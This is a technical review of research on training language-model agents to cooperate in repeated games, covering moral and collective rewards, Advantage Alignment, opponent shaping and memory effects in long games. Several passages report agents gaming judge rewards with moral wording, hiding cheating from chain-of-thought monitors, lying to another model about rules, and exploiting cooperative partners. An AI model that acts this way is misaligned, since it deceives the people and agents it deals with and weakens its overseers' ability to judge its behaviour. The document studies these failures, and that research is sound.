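The simplest change is to reward every agent with the sum of all the players' points, which amounts to a welfare weight of 1. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way nearly reach the maximum of 50 points a round when they play each other, but they average only 17.5 against the greedy agents.

A player who always asks for the fair split would have earned 25 points against a greedy partner, because it would still ask for all ten coins whenever it had the winning hand. The agents trained on the players' total points did worse, so they must sometimes have asked for fewer than ten coins even when the coins were worth more to them. Because they had played only copies of themselves, they may also have learned habits of conversation that didn't work with a different partner. In that case, their loss came partly from unfamiliarity and partly from generosity.

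Adding greedy partners to the training wouldn't necessarily fix this. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a defector gives the pair 5 points in total, while defecting gives them 2, so the summed reward favours cooperation even with a partner who always defects. Retaliation raises the total only if it leads the partner to cooperate later.

Counting the partner's points at less than full value doesn't help either. In Trust-and-Split, a player with the losing hand gains 1 point for each coin it takes and leaves its partner with 10 fewer. Any weight above 0.1 on the partner's points is enough for the player to give up the coins, compared with 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma. But the player then also gives them up to a partner who never does the same.

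A collective reward may not produce lasting cooperation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained on a collective objective. Its developers tested several checkpoints of the smaller version on a public goods game not used in training. Contributions peaked at step 100, collapsed at step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed close to the maximum throughout.

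The model's reasoning became more cautious, but the share of agents that explicitly mentioned self-interest did not rise. At step 50, 84% of the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff from keeping their tokens, and from step 150 at least 96% did. Their reasoning also grew from about 700 to 1,100 words while their coordination got worse. The collective reward apparently did not teach the model to expect others to contribute, which a cautious player needs before it contributes, whereas the punishment stage gave it a reason to expect this.

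The results also raise the question of which group the agents had learned to care about. When they could keep tokens, give them to their own team or put them in a pool for all eight agents, they never put more than 1% in the pool. The share they kept rose from 20% to around half. A reward shared within a team can teach loyalty to the team, so a test of cooperation needs to include outsiders.

### Rewarding a moral rule

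Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, built the moral principle into the reward. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small ordinary model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They used proximal policy optimisation, which is older than GRPO and estimates the expected reward instead of comparing answers within a group. In the prompt, they showed the model only the previous round, called the moves "action1" and "action2", and asked for the highest possible score. The model could write only two tokens, enough to name a move but not to produce a chain of thought.

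They compared four main rewards:

- The game reward is the model's own payoff in the round.
- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The deontological reward is −3 if the model defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- The combined reward is the model's own payoff, minus 3 for the same offence.

Every reward also gave −6 for an answer that wasn't one of the two moves. Each reward should teach the model the move that scores best in a single round. The last column shows what the model learned when it trained against a tit-for-tat partner.

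| Reward | Best move in a single round | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Always defect | Defected |
| Utilitarian | Always cooperate, which adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does | Cooperated |
| Deontological | Cooperate after a partner cooperated, no preference after a partner defected | Almost never defected against a cooperator, and mostly cooperated in general |
| Combined | Cooperate after a partner cooperated, defect after a partner defected | Avoided defecting against a cooperator, and cooperated about half the time overall |

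In the first result, the model's defection is a mistake even for a selfish player, because always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round, while always defecting soon earns only 1. The model probably learned to defect because the reward scored each answer by that round's points and ignored the partner's response. To get a selfish agent to discover cooperation, a trainer has to count the points from later rounds, as Piche and colleagues do.

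The combined reward in effect reinforces tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating if they start with mutual cooperation and keep defecting if they start with mutual defection. This may explain why the model cooperated only about half the time, since Tennant and colleagues started each training episode from a random previous round.

The deontological reward does not cover how the model treats a defector, and the model's behaviour towards defectors was unstable. During training, it came to prefer cooperation in general, but when Tennant and colleagues tested it with new labels for the moves, it mostly defected after a partner had defected. This makes the model harder to exploit, but the reward did not guarantee this behaviour.

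Tennant and colleagues also tried to remove a selfish habit. They trained the model on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on one of the two purely moral rewards for another 500. Cooperation recovered, but not to the level reached after 1,000 episodes of moral training. In the later tests, these models behaved much like those that had received only moral training. This suggests moral rewards could partly repair a model that other training has made selfish, although a habit learned in 500 episodes of one game is much shallower than one learned over a reasoning model's whole training.

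### Testing the moral rewards on other games

To test whether the model had learned a principle or only a particular move, Tennant and colleagues had it play four other games against a partner that played at random. They changed the action labels to "action3" and "action4" and measured moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward available and the reward the model received.

The models trained on the deontological reward had very low regret in every game. The utilitarian models did well in some games but badly in one called Defective Coordination, where both players earn 4 if they both choose the option labelled as defection, and only 1 if they both cooperate. Defecting would maximize the total, but the utilitarian models cooperated because they had learned to do so regardless of the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, maximizing the total and always cooperating lead to the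 same choices, so the training could not have favored one over the other.

Other checks suggest that the models relied partly on the labels and layout. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original labels, the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral ones appeared selfish, since each kept choosing the same word. Reversing both the rows and columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. When they replaced the payoffs with a story about cleaning a house with a flatmate, the models' choices moved closer to random but still leaned the way they had been trained.

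The study used five random seeds for each reward and also trained two models against each other, with broadly similar results. Its most important limitation here is that the models answered in only two tokens. A reasoning model could respond differently to the same reward, because training would also change the hundreds of words it writes before its move.

### Rewarding the reasoning

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) argue that Tennant and colleagues' test games were so similar to the training game, and the training so long, that success on them is weak evidence that the model learned a general principle. They also object that rewarding only the final move ignores how the model reached it. The Defective Coordination result supports the first criticism.

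An and Du used GRPO to reward both the decision and the reasoning. They started with 680 moral scenarios in which people disagree about what to do, each with two options. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the reasoning and choice that a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would give. An and Du trained Qwen3-4B-Base, first teaching it to write its reasoning before answering.

The model earned 3 points for the choice that fitted the target moral framework, −1 for the other choice, and −3 if its decision was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the framework, up to a maximum of 2. An and Du argue that the cap prevents the model from using the right words while making the wrong choice. The right choice does always score higher, since it earns 3 without any keywords and the wrong choice earns 1 with the full keyword bonus. But GRPO compares answers within a group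 of four. If all four make the same choice, as they would once the model has settled on its decisions, their rewards differ only by keywords, and training would only teach the model to use more of them.

An and Du trained on 119 scenarios and tested on 50 others. They scored the model's agreement with each framework relative to the other two, so a score of 0.9 does not mean 90% of its decisions matched. Utilitarian training raised the target score from 0.207 to 0.964. Deontological training raised it from 0.207 to 0.657 at step 75, after which it declined. Virtue ethics training lowered the score from its starting value of 0.586. An and Du report the best score each model reached on the test scenarios during training, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

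*MoralReason* does not test social dilemmas. Its scenarios present choices such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier or help a dying parent end their life. Nobody responds to the model's choice, and there are no payoffs to divide. Its criticism of Tennant and colleagues also applies to its own tests, which come from the same set of scenarios as the training and have the same two-option format. The study shows that rewards can change the moral choices of a model that reasons, but not that the model would cooperate with a partner when it would lose points by doing so.

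Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, returns to the prisoner's dilemma to test the reasoning reward. Three ordinary models with 8 to 27 billion parameters played against tit-for-tat. Some earned their payoff plus a reward for moral moves, as in Tennant and colleagues' study. Others earned their payoff plus half of a score for moral reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned this score after reading what they wrote, and also considered whether the reasoning supported the move.

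Training with either kind of moral reward lowered the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, from 78.0% to 66.5% on 200 questions from an ethics benchmark. The 95% interval for that drop is about 3 to 20 points. After training on payoffs alone, accuracy was 77.5%. Singh checked that the model still answered in the right format, so the drop came from changed judgements. The two smaller models' accuracy did not fall. Trainers should therefore include moral questions among the benchmarks that check for damage, even though the training is meant to improve moral judgement.

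Singh also found that a judge's scores can be useless as a reward. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.01, too little to favour one answer over another. Singh concludes that such training rewards moral language instead of moral behaviour, and warns that larger models could also learn phrases that the judge scores highly. No one has checked this judge against human opinions. Singh also cites Baker and colleagues' (2025) finding that penalising a model's chain of thought for cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Rewarding the reasoning may therefore make the chain of thought less useful for judging whether the model's policy has changed.

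None of these studies trains a large reasoning model with a shared or moral reward and measures its cooperation with thinking on and off. *Avalon-M1* comes closest, and its model became less cooperative halfway through.

### Setting up the training

Rewarding the group's total payoff suits a closed system where every agent has the same training. An agent that will meet strangers needs a reward that treats cooperators and defectors differently. Tennant and colleagues' combined reward does this simply and requires the trainer to record only the partner's last move. In a bargaining game, however, the trainer first has to define what counts as defecting.

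The moral term also has to be large enough compared with the payoffs. When the reward covers a single round, a defector earns p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S) points more than a cooperator on average, where p is the chance that the partner cooperates. The penalty has to exceed the larger of T − R and P − S to discourage defection whatever the partner does. With Tennant and colleagues' payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both differences are 1, so their penalty of 3 is ample. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the penalty must be above 2. If Tennant and colleagues' payoffs were 25 times larger, so that the highest was 100, defecting would gain 25 points and a penalty of 3 would have almost no effect.

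A penalty that is far too large causes a different problem. Trainers usually rescale rewards to a standard range, so with a penalty of 100 and the original payoffs, the one-point difference between cooperating and defecting against a defector would almost vanish. The model would learn not to betray cooperators but might never learn to defect against defectors. The penalty for badly formatted answers also has to be worse than the result of any legal move, or a model could do better by refusing to play. Tennant and colleagues set it at −6, while the worst result of a legal move is −3 with the deontological reward and −2 with the combined one.

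Training partners influence the outcome as much as the reward does. Copies of the model that learn at the same time tend to become greedy together. Piche and colleagues tried adding older copies as partners in half of the games, but still rewarded each agent for its own points. The average scores were 1.0 in the prisoner's dilemma, 83.5 in Split No-Comm and 29.0 in Trust-and-Split, all close to the greedy level. A fixed tit-for-tat partner is more useful because it responds to defection by defecting, which lowers the model's reward if that reward counts later rounds. But a model trained only against tit-for-tat could do equally well by cooperating unconditionally, so its partners should include some that always defect.

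If the average reward in self-play settles at the greedy level in the table above during training, the agents have stopped cooperating, even if the curve looks stable. A rise followed by a collapse, as in *Avalon-M1* and An and Du's deontological training, is a reason to save the model regularly and choose between the saved versions on games that are not in the final test. If the reward for reasoning rises while the moves stay the same, the model is probably learning which words the judge rewards. The trainer should also count the runs that fail. In about one in six of Tennant and colleagues' early runs, the model never produced a legal move, and they left those runs out of their analysis.

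## Training for reciprocity with Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment is a reinforcement-learning rule that rewards helping a partner who has treated the learner well and discourages helping one who has not. It uses the players' points to estimate whether the learner is helping and how the partner has treated it, so unlike Tennant and colleagues' combined reward, it needs no definition of defection for each game. The rule comes from research on opponent shaping, which means acting to influence what a partner learns.

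### Shaping a partner who is also learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. That assumption fails when both players learn, because each one's behaviour changes which moves earn the other more points. An agent that accounts for this can choose some moves for their effect on the partner's learning. If the agent reliably punishes defection, a partner that learns from its own points will defect less.

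Foerster and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected points given the partner's current parameters θ₂. A LOLA learner raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the update that the partner would make next if it were an ordinary learner. Because that update depends on how the learner plays, the learner can calculate how a change in its own play would alter the partner's. LOLA agents whose policies were simple tables of probabilities learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), although each agent cared only about its own points.

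*COLA* (2022) criticises LOLA as inconsistent, because each agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner even when the partner also uses LOLA. The computation LOLA needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, as Piche and colleagues point out, which makes it impractical for a language model with billions of them. In *LOQA* (2024), Aghajohari and colleagues avoided simulating the partner's update by assuming that the partner chooses each move according to the points it expects that move to earn. They had the learner influence those expectations.

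Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) reduced this to a short formula in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. They assume that every agent learns to maximise its own points, and that a partner chooses a move with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the total number of points the partner expects after making the move, and β sets how strongly it prefers better moves.

A self-interested learner has reason to reciprocate when its partner learns from the points it receives. If an early round went well for the learner, the learner wants the partner to repeat the move it made. The partner will do so if the move led to more points, so the learner should play the later rounds in ways that raise the partner's points. If the early round went badly, the learner should lower the partner's points so that the partner learns to avoid the move.

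### The update rule

Piche and colleagues give the learner's move in round t the credit

C_t = A_t + βγB_t(γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …)

Training makes the text that the learner wrote in that round more likely if C_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. The parts of the formula are:

- A_t is the learner's own advantage, calculated as in GRPO.
- B_t is the partner's advantage from the same round. It is positive when the learner's move was followed by a better result than usual for the partner.
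- The sum in brackets adds up the learner's advantages from earlier rounds. It is positive if the game has gone well for the learner so far.
- γ is the discount, which makes recent rounds count more.
- β sets the strength of the whole second term. If β is 0, the rule is ordinary GRPO.

With a discount γ of 0.9, a β of 1, and a learner advantage of +1 in each of the two previous rounds, the sum in brackets is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and multiplying it by βγ gives about 1.54. If the learner now makes a move with an advantage of −0.2 for itself and +0.5 for its partner, the credit is −0.2 + 1.54 × 0.5, or about +0.57, so training reinforces the move even though it is slightly bad for the learner. If the two previous advantages were −1 instead, the credit would be −0.2 − 0.77, or about −0.97, and training would discourage the same move. The table adds the cases where the move hurts the partner and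 the learner's advantage is still −0.2.

| | Move helps the partner (+0.5) | Move hurts the partner (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds went well (+1, +1) | +0.57 | −0.97 |
| Earlier rounds went badly (−1, −1) | −0.97 | +0.57 |

The rule therefore works like a welfare weight that depends on how the game has gone. The learner weights its partner's advantage at +1.54 times its own after being treated well and −1.54 times after being treated badly. A fixed weight, like the summed reward in the previous section, makes an agent generous to everyone.

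In the earlier example of four last-round games, one for each outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's own advantages total −2 for the two cooperative moves and +2 for the two defections. The partner's advantages total +4.67 when the learner cooperates and −4.67 when it defects. The update therefore favours cooperation when the weight exceeds 2/4.67, or about 0.43, and defection when the weight is lower, including at zero.

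In the first round there is no history, so the weight is zero and the learner gets only its own advantage. Opening with cooperation therefore benefits the learner only if the partner's later actions make up for the reward it gives up in that round.

The formula doesn't account for who caused the learner's good or bad results. This hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma, since the learner earns 3 or 5 points in a round when the partner cooperates and 0 or 1 when it defects. But each advantage also includes the points from all later rounds, so it only roughly measures how the partner behaved in any one round.

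The second term also depends on the size of the payoffs. It multiplies two advantages, so if all the payoffs double, the learner's own advantage doubles but the second term quadruples. A trainer therefore has to tune β together with the scale of the rewards. Piche and colleagues divide points by 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and by 100 in the two bargaining games. They use a β of 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

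Duque and colleagues prove that the rule preserves Nash equilibria, meaning that the second term has no effect on two agents who already play one. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the rule will not lead two agents who always defect back to cooperation. It has to take effect while they still sometimes cooperate.

### Adapting the rule to language models

Duque and colleagues used small networks and estimated advantages with a second network that predicts future points. Such predictions have often been unreliable in language-model training, so Piche and colleagues compare complete games that share a random seed, as in their version of GRPO. The shared seed matters more here than in ordinary GRPO. In Trust-and-Split, the game with secret hands and messages, a cooperative player earns 100 points in a round with the winning hand and nothing with the losing one. Without the comparison,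 a player with poor hands would look like one whose partner had treated it badly, and the rule would teach it to retaliate when it had only been unlucky.

In half of the training games, the learner plays against an earlier version of itself, drawn from a buffer. This alone did not prevent greedy play. Each saved version is a LoRA adapter, so storing many of them takes little space.

The rule needs the partner's advantages during training, so the trainer has to know both players' points. This is easy when copies of one model play each other, but a company couldn't apply the rule directly to games against another company's agent whose points it doesn't know. After training, the agent is an ordinary language model that sees only its own side of the game.

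Every token the learner writes in a round gets the same credit. In Trust-and-Split, training therefore reinforces or discourages an honest message together with the proposal that follows it. In a reasoning model, the credit would also cover the whole chain of thought. Piche and colleagues did not test this, because they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Each run took about 6 hours on one H100 GPU for the prisoner's dilemma, 12 for Split No-Comm and 48 for Trust-and-Split.

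They recommend using the smallest β that reliably moves training away from greedy play. If β is too small, the agents become greedy, as they do under GRPO. If it is too large, an agent can earn credit by doing badly, because when its past advantages are negative, hurting the partner makes the product in the second term positive, as in the bottom-right cell of the table above.

### Results with Qwen-2.5

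Piche and colleagues trained agents from eight random seeds and played each against a copy of itself, a cooperator, and a greedy agent. In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and greedy agent were scripts. In Trust-and-Split, they were agents trained on summed and individual rewards, respectively. The table shows average points per round.

| Game and partner | Advantage Alignment agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
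| Split No-Comm, copy of itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Split No-Comm, cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Split No-Comm, greedy agent | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Trust-and-Split, copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trust-and-Split, cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Trust-and-Split, greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

In Split No-Comm, the trained agents earn about 86% of the highest possible collective payoff when they play copies of themselves. This overstates the benefit of training, because two greedy agents already earn 65%. The trained agents closed 61% of the gap between greedy play and full cooperation in Split No-Comm and 63% in Trust-and-Split.

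The Advantage Alignment agents also lose little to greedy partners. In Trust-and-Split, they earn 26.2 points a round against them, 1.3 less than they would by being greedy too. Agents trained on the summed reward earn 17.5. Against a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents cooperate in the first round and lose it, then defect.

The trained agents punish defection but also forgive it. In one sample game of Split No-Comm, the partner defected in round two, and the agent retaliated in rounds three and four before returning to cooperation. By contrast, prompting the same base model to play tit-for-tat had not worked in either bargaining game.

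The agents take more than a fair share from unconditional cooperators, as a selfish agent has reason to do when its partner never retaliates. But some of the exploitation comes from failed training runs, because two of the eight runs in each bargaining game ended in greedy play. If those two played like fully greedy agents, the other six averaged about 43.0 points against cooperators in Trust-and-Split while their partners averaged 43.6, so they did not exploit them. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives 131 for the agents and 114 for their partners, so the successful runs still took advantage of cooperators there. Because the averages combine two kinds of agent, results for each run would be more useful to anyone choosing an agent to deploy.

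### Which parts of the method matter

Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained each version with three seeds. The table gives average points per round when the agents play themselves. The greedy levels are 1, 82.5 and 27.5.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 111.4 ± 17.0 | 41.3 ± 8.1 |
| No buffer of earlier versions | 2.84 ± 0.14 | 82.7 ± 0.2 | 42.1 ± 0.5 |
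| No comparison within shared seeds | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 108.3 ± 17.3 | 27.0 ± 1.0 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 83.5 ± 2.8 | 29.0 ± 0.9 |

Only the alignment term matters in all three games, and without it every run became greedy.

The other two components, the buffer and the shared seeds, each matter in one game. Agents trained without the buffer settled into greedy play in Split No-Comm but did as well as the full method in Trust-and-Split. Without the shared seeds, agents learned almost nothing in Trust-and-Split, where luck and messages make the points noisiest. The prisoner's dilemma has no random element, so its games are comparable without shared seeds, and the seeds make no difference.

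With three seeds, one bad run can change an average a lot, but the evidence that the buffer prevents a collapse in Split No-Comm is fairly good because all three runs without it scored close to the greedy level. Nothing here explains why the buffer should matter in one bargaining game and not the other.

### Agents trained to exploit it

A learning partner is a harder test than a scripted one because it can search for weaknesses. Piche and colleagues froze a model and trained a fresh Qwen agent against it, rewarding the new agent only for its own points. This test produced the agent that learned to cheat GPT-OSS-120B. When the frozen model was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent could not get ahead and learned to cooperate in tests covering all eight seeds.

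This is stronger evidence of conditional cooperation than the matches with fixed partners. An agent that always demanded everything would also be hard to exploit, but a new agent playing against it would have no reason to cooperate. Here, cooperation was the most profitable response the new agent found, as it would be against tit-for-tat.

The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is less informative. The Advantage Alignment agent had trained on the game, while GPT-OSS had only the prompt and little room to reason, so the difference could come from practice as much as from the training rule. A fairer comparison would run GPT-OSS at high reasoning effort, or with a warning that partners may lie about the rules. Piche and colleagues make no claim about the worst case, and an attacker with more training or a stronger base model might still find a weakness.

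### Failed runs and failed reproductions

Piche and colleagues count two failures in eight runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 7% to 59% for the true failure rate. In both bargaining games, the two failed runs ended at the score for constant greedy play. In the prisoner's dilemma, one run was unstable.

They trace the failures to a technical fault in which the probabilities the model assigned to its own text while playing diverged from those the training code computed for the same text. This led to poor updates, which caused the drifting language and badly formatted answers. Malformed answers had to be retried, which slowed the games and left time for fewer updates. A trainer can monitor the gap in probabilities and the number of retries, and stop a run when either climbs.

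The recipe also failed on Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Piche and colleagues trained the model on Trust-and-Split with the prompt and settings that had worked for Qwen, and all three runs diverged. After about 400 steps, its choice of words became increasingly random and its answers malformed. They had not tuned any settings for Olmo, so the failure may be due more to the settings than to the rule. But they have shown the method working on only one family of language models, Qwen-2.5.

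Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce the original result on small networks, the tit-for-tat behaviour that Duque and colleagues reported in the prisoner's dilemma, and failed on all six seeds. Duque and colleagues had not released code for that experiment or printed its payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs. A mistake in the reconstruction could explain the failure. With the published settings, they also reproduced LOQA's own result on only one seed in three. Duque and Aghajohari co-wrote the language-model study as well, so its success isn't independent confirmation.

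All three language-model games have two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to more players and applies it to a simulation of investment and climate, though not to language models. The second term becomes a sum, over all the other players, of each one's current advantage multiplied by the learner's past results. Because the multiplier is the same for every player, if one free-rider in a group of five lowers the learner's results, the rule discourages helping the three cooperators as much as helping the free-rider. In the public goods game, a learner can't withhold help from the free-rider alone anyway, because a contribution reaches everybody.

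### Shaping without cooperation

Opponent shaping doesn't always lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small ordinary model, on repeated games. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, so its reward included the effects of its play on the partner's learning. The shaper's prompt gave the last round's moves and a count of every outcome so far.

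When both models were ordinary learners, they fell into mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and earned 1 point a round. When one was a shaper, it steered its partner into a pattern of play that the shaper could exploit. The effect of shaping depended on the game's payoffs. It raised both models' welfare in the stag hunt, where the players do best by coordinating, and in a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma.

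Lee and colleagues found both exploitation and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They trained a network to discover its own learning rule, which uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs once training is over. By the end of 50 matches, an ordinary learner cooperated with their agent in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in 16.4%. Against a copy of itself, the agent reached 99.8% mutual cooperation. Its policy consists of five probabilities, so it is much simpler than a language model, and in a more complicated grid game the discovered rule did not shape the other player's learning.

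A trainer who uses any of these methods should therefore test the trained model against partners who are easy to exploit, as well as against copies of itself and defectors. The treatment of unconditional cooperators in Split No-Comm suggests that Advantage Alignment needs this test too.

### Training against varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to cooperate with ordinary reinforcement learning by changing only their partners. The agents, small sequence models trained from scratch, played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against scripted partners. Each scripted partner had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner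 they faced.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms. When Weis and colleagues removed the scripted partners, or kept them but told the agent whom it was facing, the agents ended in mutual defection.

Their explanation has three steps, which they tested separately. First, playing many unknown partners forces an agent to work out each partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. Second, an agent that adapts can be extorted. Third, when two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both learn to cooperate. Telling the agents who their partner is removes the need to adapt, so the first step never happens.

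This may explain why the buffer of earlier versions helped so little on its own in the language-model games. Earlier versions of a model resemble each other, and most of them are becoming greedier, whereas random scripts include partners who reward cooperation and punish defection in every combination. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and the games were ten times as long.

The approach needs no access to the partner's points and no extra term in the reward, so it would be easy to try on a language model. For the prisoner's dilemma, the scripted partners take a few lines of code. Scripting partners for a bargaining game with messages would be much harder because they would have to talk.

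### Estimating the partner's points

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, remove the need for the partner's rewards in another way. Their agent learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its moves, then swaps the two players' places and uses its own value function to estimate how many points it would earn in the partner's position. Adding this estimate to its own expected points produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting it produces a hostile one. The agent switches between the two based on a running measure of how cooperative the partner has been.

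A frozen agent of this kind taught agents with standard learning algorithms to cooperate, when they would otherwise have learned to defect. Morri and colleagues tested it on four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

For the swap to work, Morri and colleagues require both players to have the same moves and the same order of payoffs, though the amounts can differ. Trust-and-Split breaks this condition in every round, because a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and the agent would have to swap the hands as well as the moves. The method also depends on a learned value function, which Piche and colleagues replaced with whole-game comparisons because it had proved unstable in language-model training.

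## Whether the gains last in long games, other games and mixed company

Most of the experiments described so far lasted 30 rounds or fewer, and the models usually played copies of themselves or scripted partners. An agent that buys supplies for a company may deal with the same seller hundreds of times, in negotiations unlike any game its developers used, and the seller's agent may be a different model. An intervention that works in the original experiment can fail in any of these conditions, so each needs its own test.

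### Longer visible histories

The main evidence on long games comes from *The Memory Curse*, in which copies of seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds. The researchers varied the history length, the number of past rounds a model can see when it decides, from 0 to 80, and ran each setting three times. The models wrote a short chain of thought before each move. They used the prompt described earlier, which includes the 99% chance of another round, so they already had the advice that long-run prompts give.

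Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, with 2 points added for the player who made it and 2 taken from the other. Claiming 4 against a 5 therefore earns 6, and undercutting a 4 or a 3 by one point also earns one point more than matching it. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the fourth, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but a player who keeps the returns gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

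The table gives cooperation rates in percent, first with two past rounds visible and then with 80.

| 2 rounds / 80 rounds visible | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 / 21 | 44 / 5 | 42 / 3 | 29 / 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 / 100 | 75 / 4 | 93 / 13 | 93 / 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 / 100 | 74 / 53 | 70 / 35 | 51 / 10 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 / 100 | 83 / 46 | 99 / 100 | 45 / 2 |
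| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 51 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 89 / 8 | 98 / 98 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 / 85 | 75 / 50 | 25 / 17 | 38 / 35 |

The researchers report that longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They count every combination where cooperation didn't stay at 95% or above, so the 18 include some nearly flat ones, such as Mistral-7B in the trust game. In 15 of the 18, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points as the history grew from two rounds to 80. The other three all involve Mistral-7B.

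Some memory is necessary for cooperation. With no past rounds visible, six of the seven models contributed in at most 11% of public goods decisions. Cooperation usually peaked when the models saw between one and five rounds.

A ten-round test would have missed some of the worst declines. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the traveler's dilemma when given ten past rounds, but its cooperation rate fell to 67% with 20 rounds, 34% with 40 and 13% with 80.

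Qwen2.5-Coder's fall from 89% to 8% cooperation in the traveler's dilemma exaggerates the damage, since its average payoff only dropped from 4.85 points a round to 3.97. It had mostly moved from claiming 5 to claiming 4, which the researchers count as defection. Gemma lost more in the trust game, where its payoff fell from 8.59 to 5.19 and mutual defection yields 4.

Results also varied more between runs when models could see more past rounds. In the public goods game, the standard deviation across Llama-4-Scout's three runs was 0.2 points with two rounds visible and 24 points with 80. An early defection stays in the record for many rounds, so runs that begin slightly differently can end far apart. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this spread, but the largest drops in the table are too big to be chance.

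The researchers attribute the decline to a loss of forward-looking reasoning. They counted words in over 378,000 chains of thought and found that words about cooperation became rarer as the history grew, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. But their list of forward-looking terms includes phrases such as "maintain cooperat", which a model would naturally write when its partner has been cooperating for 80 rounds. The change in wording may be a result of the decline in cooperation rather than its cause.

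### Small lapses in a long game

A short calculation shows how cooperation can wear away even between players who nearly always reciprocate. Let r be the chance that a player cooperates after its partner cooperated, and f the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. Suppose two copies respond only to each other's last move. If each cooperates with probability x in one round, each cooperates in the next with probability

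f + (r − f)x

and over a long game this settles at f / (1 − r + f).

Affonso measured both chances in ten-round games. For Claude Opus 4.6, r was 92.8% and f was 4.5%. Two players with these rates who open by cooperating would cooperate about 59% of the time in round ten and eventually settle at about 38%. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since the measured rates pool many kinds of partner and include the last round, when some models defect because nobody can retaliate.

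Under the formula, raising r to 99% would bring the long-run cooperation rate to about 82%, and raising f to 20% would bring it to about 74%. But more forgiveness makes a player easier to exploit. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who forgives a constant defector 20% of the time averages 0.8 points a round, while the defector averages 1.8. Raising r reduces unprovoked defections without lowering the player's score against a constant defector, so an intervention that raises r is preferable if one is available.

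### Invented histories

To separate the effects of the history's length and content, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the trust-game prompt but replaced all but the most recent with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table shows the cooperation rates in percent. The last row comes from the main experiment, where the models saw only two real rounds.

| Rounds visible | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B |
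|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real | 7 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 35 |
| 40 invented, 40 real | 32 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 29 |
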